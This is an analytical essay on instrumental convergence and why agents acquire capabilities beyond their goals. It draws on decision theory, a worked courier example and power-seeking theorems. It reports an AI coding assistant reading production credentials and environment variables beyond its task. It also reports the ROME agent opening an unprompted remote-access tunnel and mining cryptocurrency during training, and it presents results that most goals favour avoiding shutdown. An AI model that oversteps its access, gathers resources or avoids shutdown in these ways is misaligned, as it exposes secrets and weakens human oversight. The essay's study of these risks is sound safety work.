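# Why agents acquire capabilities they do not yet need: uncertainty, experience, reversibility and reuse

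## What it means for an agent to hold more capability than its goal needs

An agent with a fixed goal sometimes acquires tools, skills, access rights or resources that the goal does not currently require. Drivers carry spare tyres, and firms keep more cash than they plan to spend this year. The usual reason is that circumstances may change too quickly for the agent to get what it needs in time. Economists and decision theorists have long studied such choices as investment under uncertainty. In AI safety, the question is whether a system with a harmless goal would gather computing power, permissions or skills beyond those its developers expected it to need, and what it would later do with them.

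TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case in which a quality assurance engineer told an AI coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token for GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code. The token was in a configuration file that also held production passwords, an authentication token for a human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks. When it worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved every environment variable on the computer (the settings that an operating system passes to programs), including further passwords. Nothing in the account, which came from the security vendor NordLayer, suggests that the assistant had a use for the extra credentials it obtained along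 with the token.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of an agent model called ROME. During reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the agent opened a remote-access channel from a cloud machine to an outside address and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. The agent had not been prompted to do either. The developers call these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under training. A channel or a stock of currency could serve some later purpose, but the behaviour alone does not show that the agent had one.

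### Agents, goals and capabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines an agent as a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. A system's degree of agency depends on the actions open to it, how consistently it pursues its goals, and its knowledge and reasoning. Here, a goal is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. A policy is the agent's strategy for pursuing its goal, a rule that assigns an action to whatever the agent has observed so far.

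A capability is anything an agent has that lets it achieve more. Skills, tools, permissions and money are all capabilities, but they behave differently once the agent has them. Spending uses up money, practice improves a skill, and someone else can usually revoke a permission.

A surplus capability is one that the agent's best plan for its current goal would not use if the environment behaved as expected. The definition refers to the best plan because real agents often settle for one that is good enough, and such a plan may use a powerful tool that the goal does not require.

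The standard model for such plans is the Markov decision process, which a car journey can illustrate. The *states* record where the car is, whether its tyres are sound and whether there is a spare in the boot. The *actions* include loading the spare, driving on and changing a wheel. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every combination of state and action. For example, driving a kilometre on sound tyres nearly always takes the car one kilometre further, but occasionally ends in a flat. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. *Rewards* assign a number to each step, positive for arriving and negative for fuel or delay.

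*Discounting* determines how much later rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward that lies *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value, and with γ at 0.99 it keeps about 90 per cent. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, so an agent with the higher γ has much more reason to give up reward now for something it may need ten steps later.

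### Why surplus depends on a forecast

A driver does not need the spare tyre on most journeys, but carrying one can still be part of the best policy, because a policy covers unlikely events as well as likely ones. The spare is surplus if the journey goes as expected, but it is not wasted, because it has value when all the possible outcomes are considered together.

Whether a capability counts as surplus also depends on the forecast. A spare tyre is surplus if punctures occur on one trip in a thousand. If the road is so bad that two trips in three end in a flat, the expected course includes changing a wheel, and the same spare is ordinary equipment for the same car and destination. Two people who agree about an agent's goal can therefore disagree about whether it has more capability than the goal needs, because their forecasts differ.

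*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to write the underlying comparison. Let *h* be the history so far and *M* a model of the environment. One policy, π_a, takes an action now (say, loading the spare) and then follows some rule for the rest of the journey. Another, π_b, takes an alternative action and then follows the same rule. The first action is preferable when

V_M(π_a | h) > V_M(π_b | h),

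where V_M is the expected value of the resulting course of events under the model *M*. Both sides have to include their costs, and a hard constraint, such as a legal weight limit, removes a policy from the comparison altogether. The shared rule matters too. It has to be one that would fit the spare after a puncture, since otherwise loading the tyre is pure cost. And because the forecast enters through *M*, a different model can reverse the inequality while the goal stays fixed.

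### Four kinds of uncertainty

A driver who knows the odds that a tyre will fail, but not whether it will, faces the simplest kind of uncertainty. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees of this sort, in which the agent chooses at some nodes, chance determines the outcome at others, and every chance branch has a predetermined probability. Such an agent learns nothing about the risk of a puncture from further driving, because it already knows the correct probability.

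Often the agent does not know the odds. A driver new to a region may find a puncture rate of one trip in fifty as plausible as one in five hundred. Each trip gives the driver evidence about the rate, and two flats in a week would justify packing a second spare. Economists often call this ambiguity, to distinguish it from risk with known odds.

The rules of the environment may also change. A road authority might resurface the route, or a software company might withdraw an interface that an agent's tool depended on. Old observations then become less useful. A hundred trouble-free trips on the old surface are weak evidence about the new one, and a tool that worked yesterday may not work today.

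Finally, an agent may understand its environment well and still not know what it will have to do there. A breakdown service always has the same goal, to get its customers' vehicles moving, but it finds out each morning which vehicles those are. It therefore has to guess at future jobs when it chooses which parts to stock. An AI assistant that takes whatever request comes next also has a fixed goal with varying tasks under it.

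A modeller can represent all of these in a single Markov decision process by expanding the state to include the current rules, the current task or the agent's beliefs about the odds. The expanded model still needs probabilities, however, and nobody may have good ones for new rules or unfamiliar tasks.

Tarsney models an observer's ignorance of the agent's goal with a randomly generated utility function, that is, a random assignment of values to outcomes. The distribution must treat outcomes alike, so that swapping the values of two outcomes leaves an assignment just as probable, and it must not rule out any assignment in advance. The agent itself has one utility function and acts on it.

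Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article, illustrates what an observer can infer without knowing an agent's goal. A traveller finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller cannot say what the machine makes but can infer that its builders needed to move energy efficiently, because builders with very different purposes would have needed that. The article also points out that if a particular oak tree is precious to someone, it is irrelevant that most other goals the person might have had would favour cutting it down for wood. An onlooker can therefore use a finding that most goals favour acquiring some capability to predict what an agent will do, but the finding gives an agent whose own goal is an exception no reason to acquire it. POWER, the measure in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, also averages over possible goals, whereas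 empowerment, a measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, makes no reference to goals.

### The original claims about resources and self-improvement

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Two of these drives concern capabilities. The first is to acquire resources. All computation and physical action require space, time, matter and free energy, and Arbital quotes the paper as saying that "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The second is to self-improve. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 presentation, Omohundro argued that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, performs better from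 then on.

His main example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argues that it would have reasons to seek more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. He adds that such systems will prefer to acquire resources early, so that they can use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them. This comes close to acquiring capabilities before they are needed, but the reasons differ from those for carrying a spare tyre. The robot can use extra computing power in its next game, and the argument does not depend on the robot being unsure what it will need, so most of what it acquires would not count as surplus in the sense defined above.

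Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The thesis holds that attaining certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes cognitive enhancement and resource acquisition. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can share a fairly convergent instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return, without having an urge to do it.

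Bostrom also qualified the thesis in ways that later summaries tend to omit. Which cognitive abilities are useful depends on the agent's final goals and its situation. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge, and if knowledge takes time, effort or storage, the agent may prefer to have less. He cites the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. To benefit from better technology, an agent must obtain it, learn to use it and fit it to what it already has. Even a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop a technology it foresaw no use for. Agents that cannot easily gather resources may often find better technology not worth the investment.

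The same paper argues that an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck that it had made 32, provided the extra resources had no relevant downside and no better action was available. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but even a tiny gain is worth pursuing if it has no downside. Much of the disagreement over how far the thesis reaches is therefore about downsides and alternatives. Acquiring a capability is not necessarily the best plan just because the capability would help. Arbital gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which would get the traveller there, but so would a $400 ticket.

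*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) reaches a similar position from philosophy. It argues that an imposed end, a time horizon and an environment together make certain means necessary. If training rewards long-range planning and the system then works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary even though no designer specified it. Instrumental goals can also arise by accident, when separate causal chains happen to cross. The mining episode in ROME's training could be either necessary or accidental in this sense.

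### Acquisition, retention and reuse

An agent acquires a capability when it obtains something it did not have. It retains the capability if it keeps it after the task or risk that prompted the acquisition has passed, and reuses the capability when it applies it to a later task. Evidence of one of these steps is not evidence of the others, and the cases in news reports and experiments usually provide evidence of only one.

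The coding assistant is an example of acquiring a capability, which it did ten times. It read the file again in each session instead of reading it once and keeping the passwords for three weeks. TechRadar reports no later task in which it used them.

Experiments on tool choice are narrower still. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies what it calls over-privileged tool selection, in which an agent picks a tool with more authority than the task needs even though a weaker one would do. The agents choose among tools the experimenters supply, in simulated exchanges of five turns, so the results show which available tools they prefer but not whether they would obtain a tool for later use.

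Whether a capability is excessive in such a test also depends on what the agent expects to happen. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), the first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error. The researchers count separately whether an agent picks a high-privilege tool first, whether it picks one before trying all the standard tools, and whether it uses one at all. An agent doesn't need the stronger tool if it expects the error to clear, but it has a reason to use it if it thinks the error is permanent.

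An agent can keep capabilities it does not need without deciding to. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports an analysis by Arrakis Security of thousands of agents on its customers' systems. About 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run in 180, yet inactive agents kept their credentials and connections. Some of them run quarterly, so the 60-day figure overstates how many are abandoned. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says that in most companies nobody owns the agent, so nobody removes anything. The credentials remain because removing them takes effort, not because anyone has forecast a need for them.

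Showing that an agent has reused a capability requires evidence from at least two tasks, but the capability need not have been surplus when the agent acquired it. For example, an agent may write a script because its current job requires one. The script becomes surplus only when that job ends and the script is no longer needed. If the agent keeps the script and runs it in the next job, it has reused a capability that it did not acquire as a precaution.

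## Why an unpredictable environment makes extra capabilities worth acquiring

Suppose a courier has a contract to deliver parcels along one road for ten periods. In each period, a blockage closes the road with probability 0.2 and costs the courier 10 in late fees. The courier can acquire an off-road capability (heavy tyres and the training to use them) for 12, which makes blockages harmless from then on. Acquiring it takes time, so a courier who orders it after a blockage has begun still pays that blockage's late fees. The courier knows the odds, cannot resell the equipment and cares only about expected total cost.

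A courier that never buys expects two blockages and therefore a cost of 20. A courier that buys before the first period pays 12 whatever happens. It could also do without the capability until the first blockage and then decide. If that blockage comes in period *k*, the courier pays 10 and has 10 − *k* periods left, each with an expected cost of 2. Buying then saves money only if more than six periods remain. The courier therefore buys if the first blockage comes in one of the first three periods, breaks even in the fourth and takes its chances after that. The expected cost, summed over *k* from 1 to 10, is

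Σ 0.8^(k−1) × 0.2 × [10 + min(12, 2(10 − k))] ≈ 17.9.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never buy | 20 |
| Wait for the first blockage, then decide | 17.9 |
| Buy before the first period | 12 |
| Buy at the moment of need, if that were possible | 10.7 |

Waiting does badly because the courier bears the loss from the first blockage and learns nothing from it, since it already knows the odds. A courier that was unsure of the odds would learn something, and could have a reason to delay a purchase it cannot undo. There is about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) that no blockage occurs and the courier has spent 12 on something it never uses, but buying was still the right decision given what it knew at the time.

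This is not a clear case of capability surplus in the sense defined earlier, because the courier probably doesn't need the capability for the next delivery but probably will need it during the contract, when two blockages are expected. The case is clearer when blockages are rarer and more expensive. If each one costs 100 and has a probability of 0.02 per period, never buying still costs 20 in expectation and buying at the start still costs 12, but the capability now goes unused in 82 per cent of contracts. Waiting for the first blockage costs about 19.8, almost as much as never buying, because by then the courier has usually suffered the only blockage it will meet. An agent that prepares well for rare and costly events will therefore usually hold equipment that it never uses.

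### Lead time, horizon and upkeep

The courier has no reason to buy in advance if it can get the capability when it needs it. It then pays 12 only if a blockage occurs, so its expected cost is at most 12 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 10.7, and it never owns equipment it has not used. But the advantage of buying on demand is small. If the on-demand price rises to about 13.6, 13 per cent above the advance price, buying at the start is just as cheap. An agent can therefore have a reason to acquire a capability early even when it could get one in an emergency, if the emergency price is somewhat higher.

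An AI agent likewise gains little from holding a database permission in advance if it can get one within seconds of asking, but it gains a lot if approval takes two days and the work is due tomorrow.

A very long lead time, however, can make the equipment not worth buying. If the off-road equipment takes four periods to arrive, it protects the courier in only six of the ten periods and saves 12 in expected fees, which equals its price. With a longer delay, the courier should not order it.

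The length of the contract also matters. At an expected loss of 2 per period, buying the capability saves money only if the contract lasts more than six periods. Discounting future costs has an effect similar to shortening the contract. If the courier multiplies costs by 0.9 for each period of delay, counting the first period in full, the expected late fees are worth about 13.0 today and buying is still slightly better. If it multiplies them by 0.8, they are worth about 8.9 and it should not buy.

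Upkeep adds to the price in every period, whether or not there is a blockage. Over ten periods the courier can afford upkeep of up to 0.8 per period before never buying becomes cheaper. All of these conditions except lead time fit into one inequality. With blockage probability *p*, loss *L*, price *C*, upkeep *m* and *T* periods, buying at the start beats never buying when

p × L × T > C + m × T.

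With the original figures and no upkeep, the courier should buy if *p* exceeds 0.12. With upkeep of 0.5 per period, the threshold rises to 0.17.

### Flexibility as a choice between menus

Economists treat a purchase like the courier's as a choice between menus, in which the agent picks a set of options now and chooses one option from it later. The founding result comes from *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979). In its setting, a menu is always at least as good as any of its subsets, and the union of two menus may be strictly better than either one. An agent that valued a menu only by the one option it now expects to choose would never find the union strictly better than both menus, because the other options would add nothing.

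Ahn and Sarver (2013) illustrate the idea with a diner who does not know whether she will want salad or steak that evening, and who therefore prefers a restaurant that serves both. Suppose she is equally likely to want either, and that a meal is worth 10 to her if it is the one she wants and 4 if it is not. A restaurant that serves only one of the dishes is worth 7 on average. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because she can order after she knows what she wants. The second dish adds 3, although she will eat only one of the two.

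Sadowski, in a draft paper on the same kind of preference, writes Kreps's representation as

V(A) = Σ μ(s) × max u_s(x),

where *A* is the menu, *s* runs over the possible future states, μ(*s*) is the weight on each state, and the maximum is over the options *x* in *A*. The order of the operations explains the result. The agent picks the best option separately in each state and only then averages, so an option that is best in just one state can raise the value of the menu. For the courier, the off-road route adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 per period, or 20 over the contract, against a price of 12.

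The formula also implies that an observer who sees only the purchase cannot tell whether the courier thinks a blockage is likely or thinks it is unlikely but would be very harmful. Doubling the weight on a state and halving all the utilities in it leaves *V* unchanged. For example, a blockage with probability 0.2 and a loss of 10 gives the courier exactly as much reason to buy as one with probability 0.02 and a loss of 100.

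Kreps's states are usually read as uncertain future tastes, which an agent with a fixed goal does not have. *Models of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2011) gives a version that suits such an agent better. Its decision maker expects to receive information before choosing from the menu, so he is uncertain what he will believe when he chooses. The paper relates a stronger preference for flexibility to expecting to learn more. If the diner had to order before knowing her mood, the second dish would be worth nothing to her. Likewise, an agent that expects to learn nothing useful before it acts has no reason to acquire more options.

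This theory assumes that adding options to a menu takes no resources, so a larger menu is never worse. Real agents, however, need resources to obtain and keep tools and permissions. An agent also values an option only in states it has thought of, so a courier that has never considered floods will not buy a boat to prepare for them, however likely they are. Ahn and Sarver characterise agents who completely overlook some of the states that later come about.

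### Saving and insurance

Households often save more when their future income becomes less certain, even if its average stays the same. Economists call the extra amount precautionary saving. Take someone who earns 10 this year and will earn either 5 or 15 next year with equal probability. Suppose savings earn no interest and the person's utility is the logarithm of what they spend. They would save nothing if next year's income were certain to be 10, but with the uncertain income they save about 1.12.

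The person saves more because uncertainty raises the average value of an extra unit of spending next year. Under logarithmic utility, an extra unit is worth 1/10 when the person spends 10, 1/5 when they spend 5, and 1/15 when they spend 15. The average of 1/5 and 1/15 is about 0.133, which is more than 0.1, so the person gains by moving some spending into next year. A dislike of risk is not enough to produce this effect. If the value of an extra unit fell in a straight line as spending rose, the person would still dislike risk, but the average would equal 0.1 and uncertainty would cause no extra saving. A risk-neutral agent, for which every unit is worth the same, has no precautionary motive of this kind.

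The courier is risk neutral, and it buys the off-road capability because the capability costs 12 and prevents an expected 20 in late fees. Insurance would instead pay the late fees after they occur, and an insurer that expects to pay out 20 must charge more than 20 to stay in business. A risk-neutral courier would therefore refuse the policy but still buy the capability, which prevents the loss instead of passing it to someone else. A risk-averse courier might buy either, and would pay more than 20 for the capability because it removes the risk of late fees from four or five blockages. Risk aversion therefore widens the range of capabilities worth acquiring, but some are worth acquiring without it.

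A cash reserve and a capability also protect against different things. Cash suits an agent that cannot predict its needs, because it can pay for whatever the agent turns out to need. It helps little when a problem arrives before the agent can obtain the remedy. A courier that saves the 12 can order the off-road equipment later, but it still bears the loss from the current blockage.

### Agents that must stop when their resources run out

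A risk-neutral agent can nevertheless act cautiously if it has to stop once its money is gone. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent whose rewards add to or subtract from a budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent earns nothing more, and it never loses more than it has. With budget *b*, its value at time *t* is

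v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + E[v_{t+1}(b′)],

where *R* is the reward, *b′* is the next budget and a budget of zero has no future value. The expression max(−*b*, *R*) caps the loss at the current budget, which makes gambles attractive. The other term counts future rewards only if the agent survives, which makes them unattractive.

The number of periods left determines which effect dominates. When its budget is low, the agent prefers a safe action if many periods remain, even if another action has a higher expected reward, but it prefers the gamble if few remain. The paper's running example is an AI assistant whose user will leave once their accumulated satisfaction, which is the assistant's budget, falls to zero. Asking for more detail always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, averaging 7. An extreme answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses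 100 otherwise, averaging 4.5. In the last round, with a budget of 10, neither answer can lose more than 10. The averages become 8 and 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer.

The constraint therefore gives a risk-neutral agent with a long future a reason to hold more resources than it plans to spend, but not to accumulate them without limit. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, in this model, an agent above some budget takes the action with the highest expected reward, as if there were no constraint. A reserve that could absorb the worst loss in every remaining period is always enough, and the amount required falls as fewer periods remain.

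Their agent can choose among gambles but cannot buy protection. A budget constraint would make protection more valuable to the courier, but could also make it unaffordable. Two blockages would bankrupt a courier with 15 in hand, which would then lose any later income on top of the late fees. A courier with 11 in hand has even more reason to want protection but cannot afford the equipment.

The paper also includes a small test on language models available in 2025. The models started with $1 and chose between a coin that always paid $1 and a coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. With ten rounds to play, all five models chose the safe coin. With three rounds, the risky coin is the better opening choice (an expected final wealth of about $6.88 against $6.50). The three reasoning models chose it when told to take as much time as they needed, but chose the safe coin when told to answer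 quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose the safe coin. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as qualitative and do not claim statistical significance. The explanation from OpenAI's o3 was that bankruptcy caps the loss, while the one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about the chance to build a larger bankroll.

### Planners that never begin to build

An agent may fail to acquire a worthwhile capability because it does not plan far enough ahead. For example, a courier with a ten-period contract might make a new plan each morning that covers only three periods. Each morning it decides against buying a capability for 12 because it expects to save only 6 over those three periods. Its expected cost over the whole contract is 20, but it would have paid 12 if it had planned for all ten periods.

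Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, prove a stronger result about automated scientific discovery, where a system must often build an instrument before it can make the measurement it needs. They study planners that rank each action by how much information about the answer it can produce within *d* steps, relative to its cost. The planner must determine whether a hidden answer is yes or no, with both equally likely at the start. It can always run a weak test, which costs 1 and is right with probability (1 + γ)/2, or 51 per cent of the time if γ is 0.02. An exact test also costs 1, but becomes available only after a chain of *d* + 1 building steps, none of which reveals anything about the answer.

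Such a planner never takes the first building step. The exact test lies beyond its horizon, so within *d* steps building looks the same as wasting a step. The planner prefers any test that provides any information at all, so it runs the weak test. That leaves the exact test as far away as before, and the planner makes the same choice at the next step.

The resulting waste has no upper limit. If each building step costs *c*, the best plan costs at most (*d* + 1)*c* + 1, while the number of weak tests required grows in proportion to log(1/ε)/γ², where ε is the acceptable probability of error. That number rises without bound as γ approaches zero. A planner with a slightly longer horizon can solve any particular problem of this kind, but for every fixed horizon there is a problem whose chain is one step longer.

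Hassoon and Dredze illustrated the theorem with simulated Boolean circuits, networks of simple logical operations, in which the planner had to build tools to measure the inner parts. With a chain of two tools, a build cost of 3 each and a budget of 30, an information-based planner that looked one step ahead built nothing and failed in all 100 simulated worlds. Their own planner, CG-Plan, which adds an estimate of the cost of the tools still missing, succeeded in all 100 at an average cost of 9.2. When they varied how far ahead the information-based planner looked, it succeeded only if the chain had fewer tools than the number of steps it looked ahead, with the final measurement counted as one step.

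The paper limits this result to planners that value actions only by the information gained within a fixed horizon. It does not cover planners that search deeply or assign separate value to new capabilities, and a language model might assign such a value when judging what to do next. The test problems were also built to contain long chains, so they don't show how common such chains are in real science. When the weak test was informative enough, the short-sighted planner succeeded every time and spent less than CG-Plan.

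Some planners in the simulations also built tools they did not need. A version of CG-Plan that did not compare building tools with measuring directly made two useless tools whenever measuring directly had a low cost, which raised its average cost from 4.1 to 9.2. A planner that acted at random one time in ten built an average of 13 tools when 64 useless ones were on offer. A general-purpose search method with a moderate computing budget built 5.2 tools on average when it needed only four. These planners built extra tools because they misjudged the tools' value or chose at random, not because they were preparing for an uncertain future, so an observer cannot infer from unused capabilities that an agent acquired them as a precaution.

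### The argument from robustness

In the philosophy manuscript *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that instrumental convergence is plausible because agents prepare for an uncertain world. They think discussions of power-seeking AI conflate several meanings of "power". *Resource control power* is control over things that matter to people, such as money, raw materials or other people's decisions. *Goal robust power* is a position from which an agent can achieve its own fixed goal in varying circumstances. An agent has *goal agnostic power* if it is well placed to achieve many different goals, from the viewpoint of an observer who does not know which goal it has.

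Two people going to an airport both plan to take the bus, but only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. The money makes that person's plan more robust, and in this sense makes the person more powerful, even if the bus arrives on time. Early in a chess game, a player tries to control the centre because it will help against many possible replies, not because it is part of a worked-out checkmate. When someone wants a sandwich and already has the ingredients at home, the plan needs little protection, so there is little reason to prepare.

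Levinstein and Rushing argue that an agent with a distant goal cannot work out every step in advance, because other agents and chance events will interfere. It therefore has reason to put itself in a position to succeed in many possible futures. Agents with different goals will converge on robust plans, but not necessarily on the same possessions, because what makes a plan robust depends on the goal and on what the agent can already do. Money is of little use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car helps a commuter more if the commuter can drive. Levinstein and Rushing allow an exception for fragile plans with a small chance of extreme success. The gambling agents of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, which have little money and little time, are close to that exception.

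An agent may therefore seek robustness without seeking much control. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems needs some money and would cross the street for $10 million, but she might not spend years getting rich. Levinstein and Rushing also imagine an AI that aims to calculate digits of π. It might do better to ensure a healthy economy that produces chips than to seize the chip factories. They accept that taking control could be the best plan if, for instance, the AI saw people as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. They conclude that without knowing an AI's goal and how it could achieve that goal robustly, people should be agnostic about whether it would seek power in a way that threatens humanity. They personally put the probability that an advanced system would do so at 25 per cent.

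The courier example supports the central part of this argument. The courier's goal stays the same, and whether it buys off-road tyres depends on the blockages, the lead time and the length of the contract. It also stops acquiring capabilities once more of them would not change the outcome. For example, it has no reason to buy a second set of tyres, since the first set already makes blockages harmless.

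Robustness cannot be the whole basis of instrumental convergence. If the road were blocked in every period, the courier would buy the same equipment even though nothing was uncertain. Omohundro's chess robot would seek more computing power because it could use it in the next game. An agent whose goal directly consumes a resource, such as making as many steel objects as possible, has a reason to acquire that resource even in a perfectly predictable world. The robustness argument explains why an agent would hold things its expected plan does not use, but it does not show that acquisition will be modest when the goal has no limit.

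The π example is also less reassuring than it may seem, because an AI that relies on the wider economy needs people to keep selling it chips, and they might stop. Whether reliance or ownership is more robust depends on how likely they are to stop and how much the AI could do about it. Levinstein and Rushing give no model that would settle the question.

They argue that robust planning requires an agent to work backwards from its goal to the conditions that must hold first, and the experiments on tool building give this some support. CG-Plan works backwards when it adds up the cost of the tools needed to answer its question. It built exactly two tools in every world, whether each stage had zero or eight useless alternatives. However, CG-Plan knew which tools led to which measurements. An agent that does not know what it will need cannot plan backwards in this way, so a wider stock of capabilities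 becomes more attractive.

Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but notes that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. Off-road tyres help when the road is closed, and a second van helps when the first breaks down. Neither is useful in every situation where the other is, so an observer who knows only that agents seek power cannot predict which one the courier will buy.

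### Narrow safeguards and simpler environments

Even an agent that needs protection may not need a general capability. Suppose three quarters of the courier's blockages occur at one bridge, and a pass for a private crossing nearby costs 5. With the pass, the courier still expects to lose 5 to blockages elsewhere, so its expected total cost is 10, compared with 12 for the off-road capability. Once it has the pass, the off-road capability would save only another 5, so it is no longer worth buying.

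The courier could also make blockages less likely by having the roadside drains cleared. If this costs 6 and reduces the probability of a blockage from 0.2 to 0.05, the total expected cost is 11, which is also less than the cost of going off-road.

In the blog post *Simplifying the environment*, Sotala proposes that making the world more predictable is a convergent instrumental goal, because a simpler environment takes less computation to navigate. His examples include buildings with controlled indoor conditions, layers of abstraction that let programmers ignore details, and insurance that people buy although they know it has a negative expected value. A reader replied that ordinary risk aversion explains the insurance, since losing money hurts more when a person has less of it, and Sotala accepted the point. He notes an exception for contests, where Go players who are losing sometimes complicate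 the position in the hope that their opponent will make a mistake.

Simplifying the environment can require an agent to acquire more. Sotala quotes a list by Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995) of ways in which agents stabilise their surroundings. One is to make sure that a resource is always available, so that the agent can plan on having it. For a household this means keeping a full cupboard, which is a surplus. The courier may also need to obtain authority over the road before clearing the drains.

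General capabilities do better when there are many possible problems. If the courier's blockages were spread evenly over five bridges, each with its own pass, every pass would cost 5 and save only 4, so none would be worth buying. The off-road equipment would still cost 12 and save 20. General capabilities also do better when the agent does not know what work it will have next. Suppose the courier may receive a second ten-period contract on a different road, where a local pass and the remaining blockages would again cost it 10. The off-road equipment would serve both contracts for 12. If the chance of a second contract is above one in five, the equipment is cheaper on average, even though the pass is the better choice for the contract the courier already has.

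## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

The courier knew its goal and prepared for an uncertain road. A separate group of theorems concerns an observer who knows the environment but not the agent's goal, and wants to predict what the agent will do. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves that in certain environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open.

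### The definition of POWER

In their model, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of a Markov decision process. They define the POWER of a state *s* as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

The term V*_R(s, γ) is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that an agent with reward function *R* can obtain starting from *s*. The expectation E averages over a probability distribution over reward functions, so a state has high POWER if agents with many different goals could do well from it. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. An agent that earns 1 in every later step collects a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns that total into 1, so POWER is a kind of average reward per step.

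Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to one end state, and the right corridor leads to a choice of three. Once the agent enters an end state, it stays there for good. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The one end-state reward available from the left corridor averages 0.5, while the best of the three available from the right averages 0.75. These averages are the POWER of the two corridors for any γ between 0 and 1.

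Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best for three quarters of goals if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. A less patient agent also cares about the reward in the corridor, which is as likely to be higher on the left as on the right. Going right is best for 67.5 per cent of goals when γ is 0.5, and this share falls to half as γ approaches 0.

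### The theorem on keeping options open

These shares depend on the distribution of goals. If nearly all goals rewarded the left end state, the left corridor would have more POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" without relying on one distribution. They take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They count an action as optimal for most goals if, whichever reward function they start from, at least as many rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative. They apply the same test to distributions of reward functions.

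The theorem compares two actions, *a* and *a′*, available to the agent in state *s*. It represents each policy by how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. The main condition is that the visit frequencies possible after *a* include a copy of those possible after *a′*. A copy is the result of swapping the labels of some pairs of states and leaving the rest alone. At the fork, swapping the two corridors, and the left end state with one of the right ones, turns the left journey into one of the right journeys.

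If such a copy exists, two results follow for every discount rate:

- For most distributions of goals, *a* leads to at least as much POWER as *a′*, provided that the agent cannot return to *s* after taking *a′*.
- For most distributions of goals, *a* is at least as likely to be optimal as *a′*, provided that the only way from *s* to the states beyond these two actions is to take one of them, or an action with identical effects.

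The advantage is strict if *a* also allows a journey that has no counterpart under *a′* and is the single best choice for some goal.

The proof pairs each reward function that makes going left strictly better with one that makes going right strictly better, by swapping its rewards according to the relabelling. No two reward functions have the same partner, so those that favour the left cannot outnumber those that favour the right.

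Having more options is not enough if they don't include a relabelled copy of the smaller set. Suppose the left action produces outcome A for certain, while the right action offers a choice of two lotteries, one with a 70 per cent chance of B and a 30 per cent chance of C, and the other with those chances reversed. The right action's options include no copy of the left's, because relabelling outcomes can't turn a certain outcome into a lottery. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 in some order, the certain outcome is worth more than the better lottery in four of the six possible orders, but if the middle value is 0.5, the better lottery is worth more in four of the six.

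The copy condition is hard to satisfy, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result for agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. This result compares only the patterns of states in which an agent could remain, and ignores the states it passes through first. It implies that if such an agent could stay for ever in any of several states, it will tend not to end up in any particular one of them. Many models represent shutdown as one state with no exit, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive gives access to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

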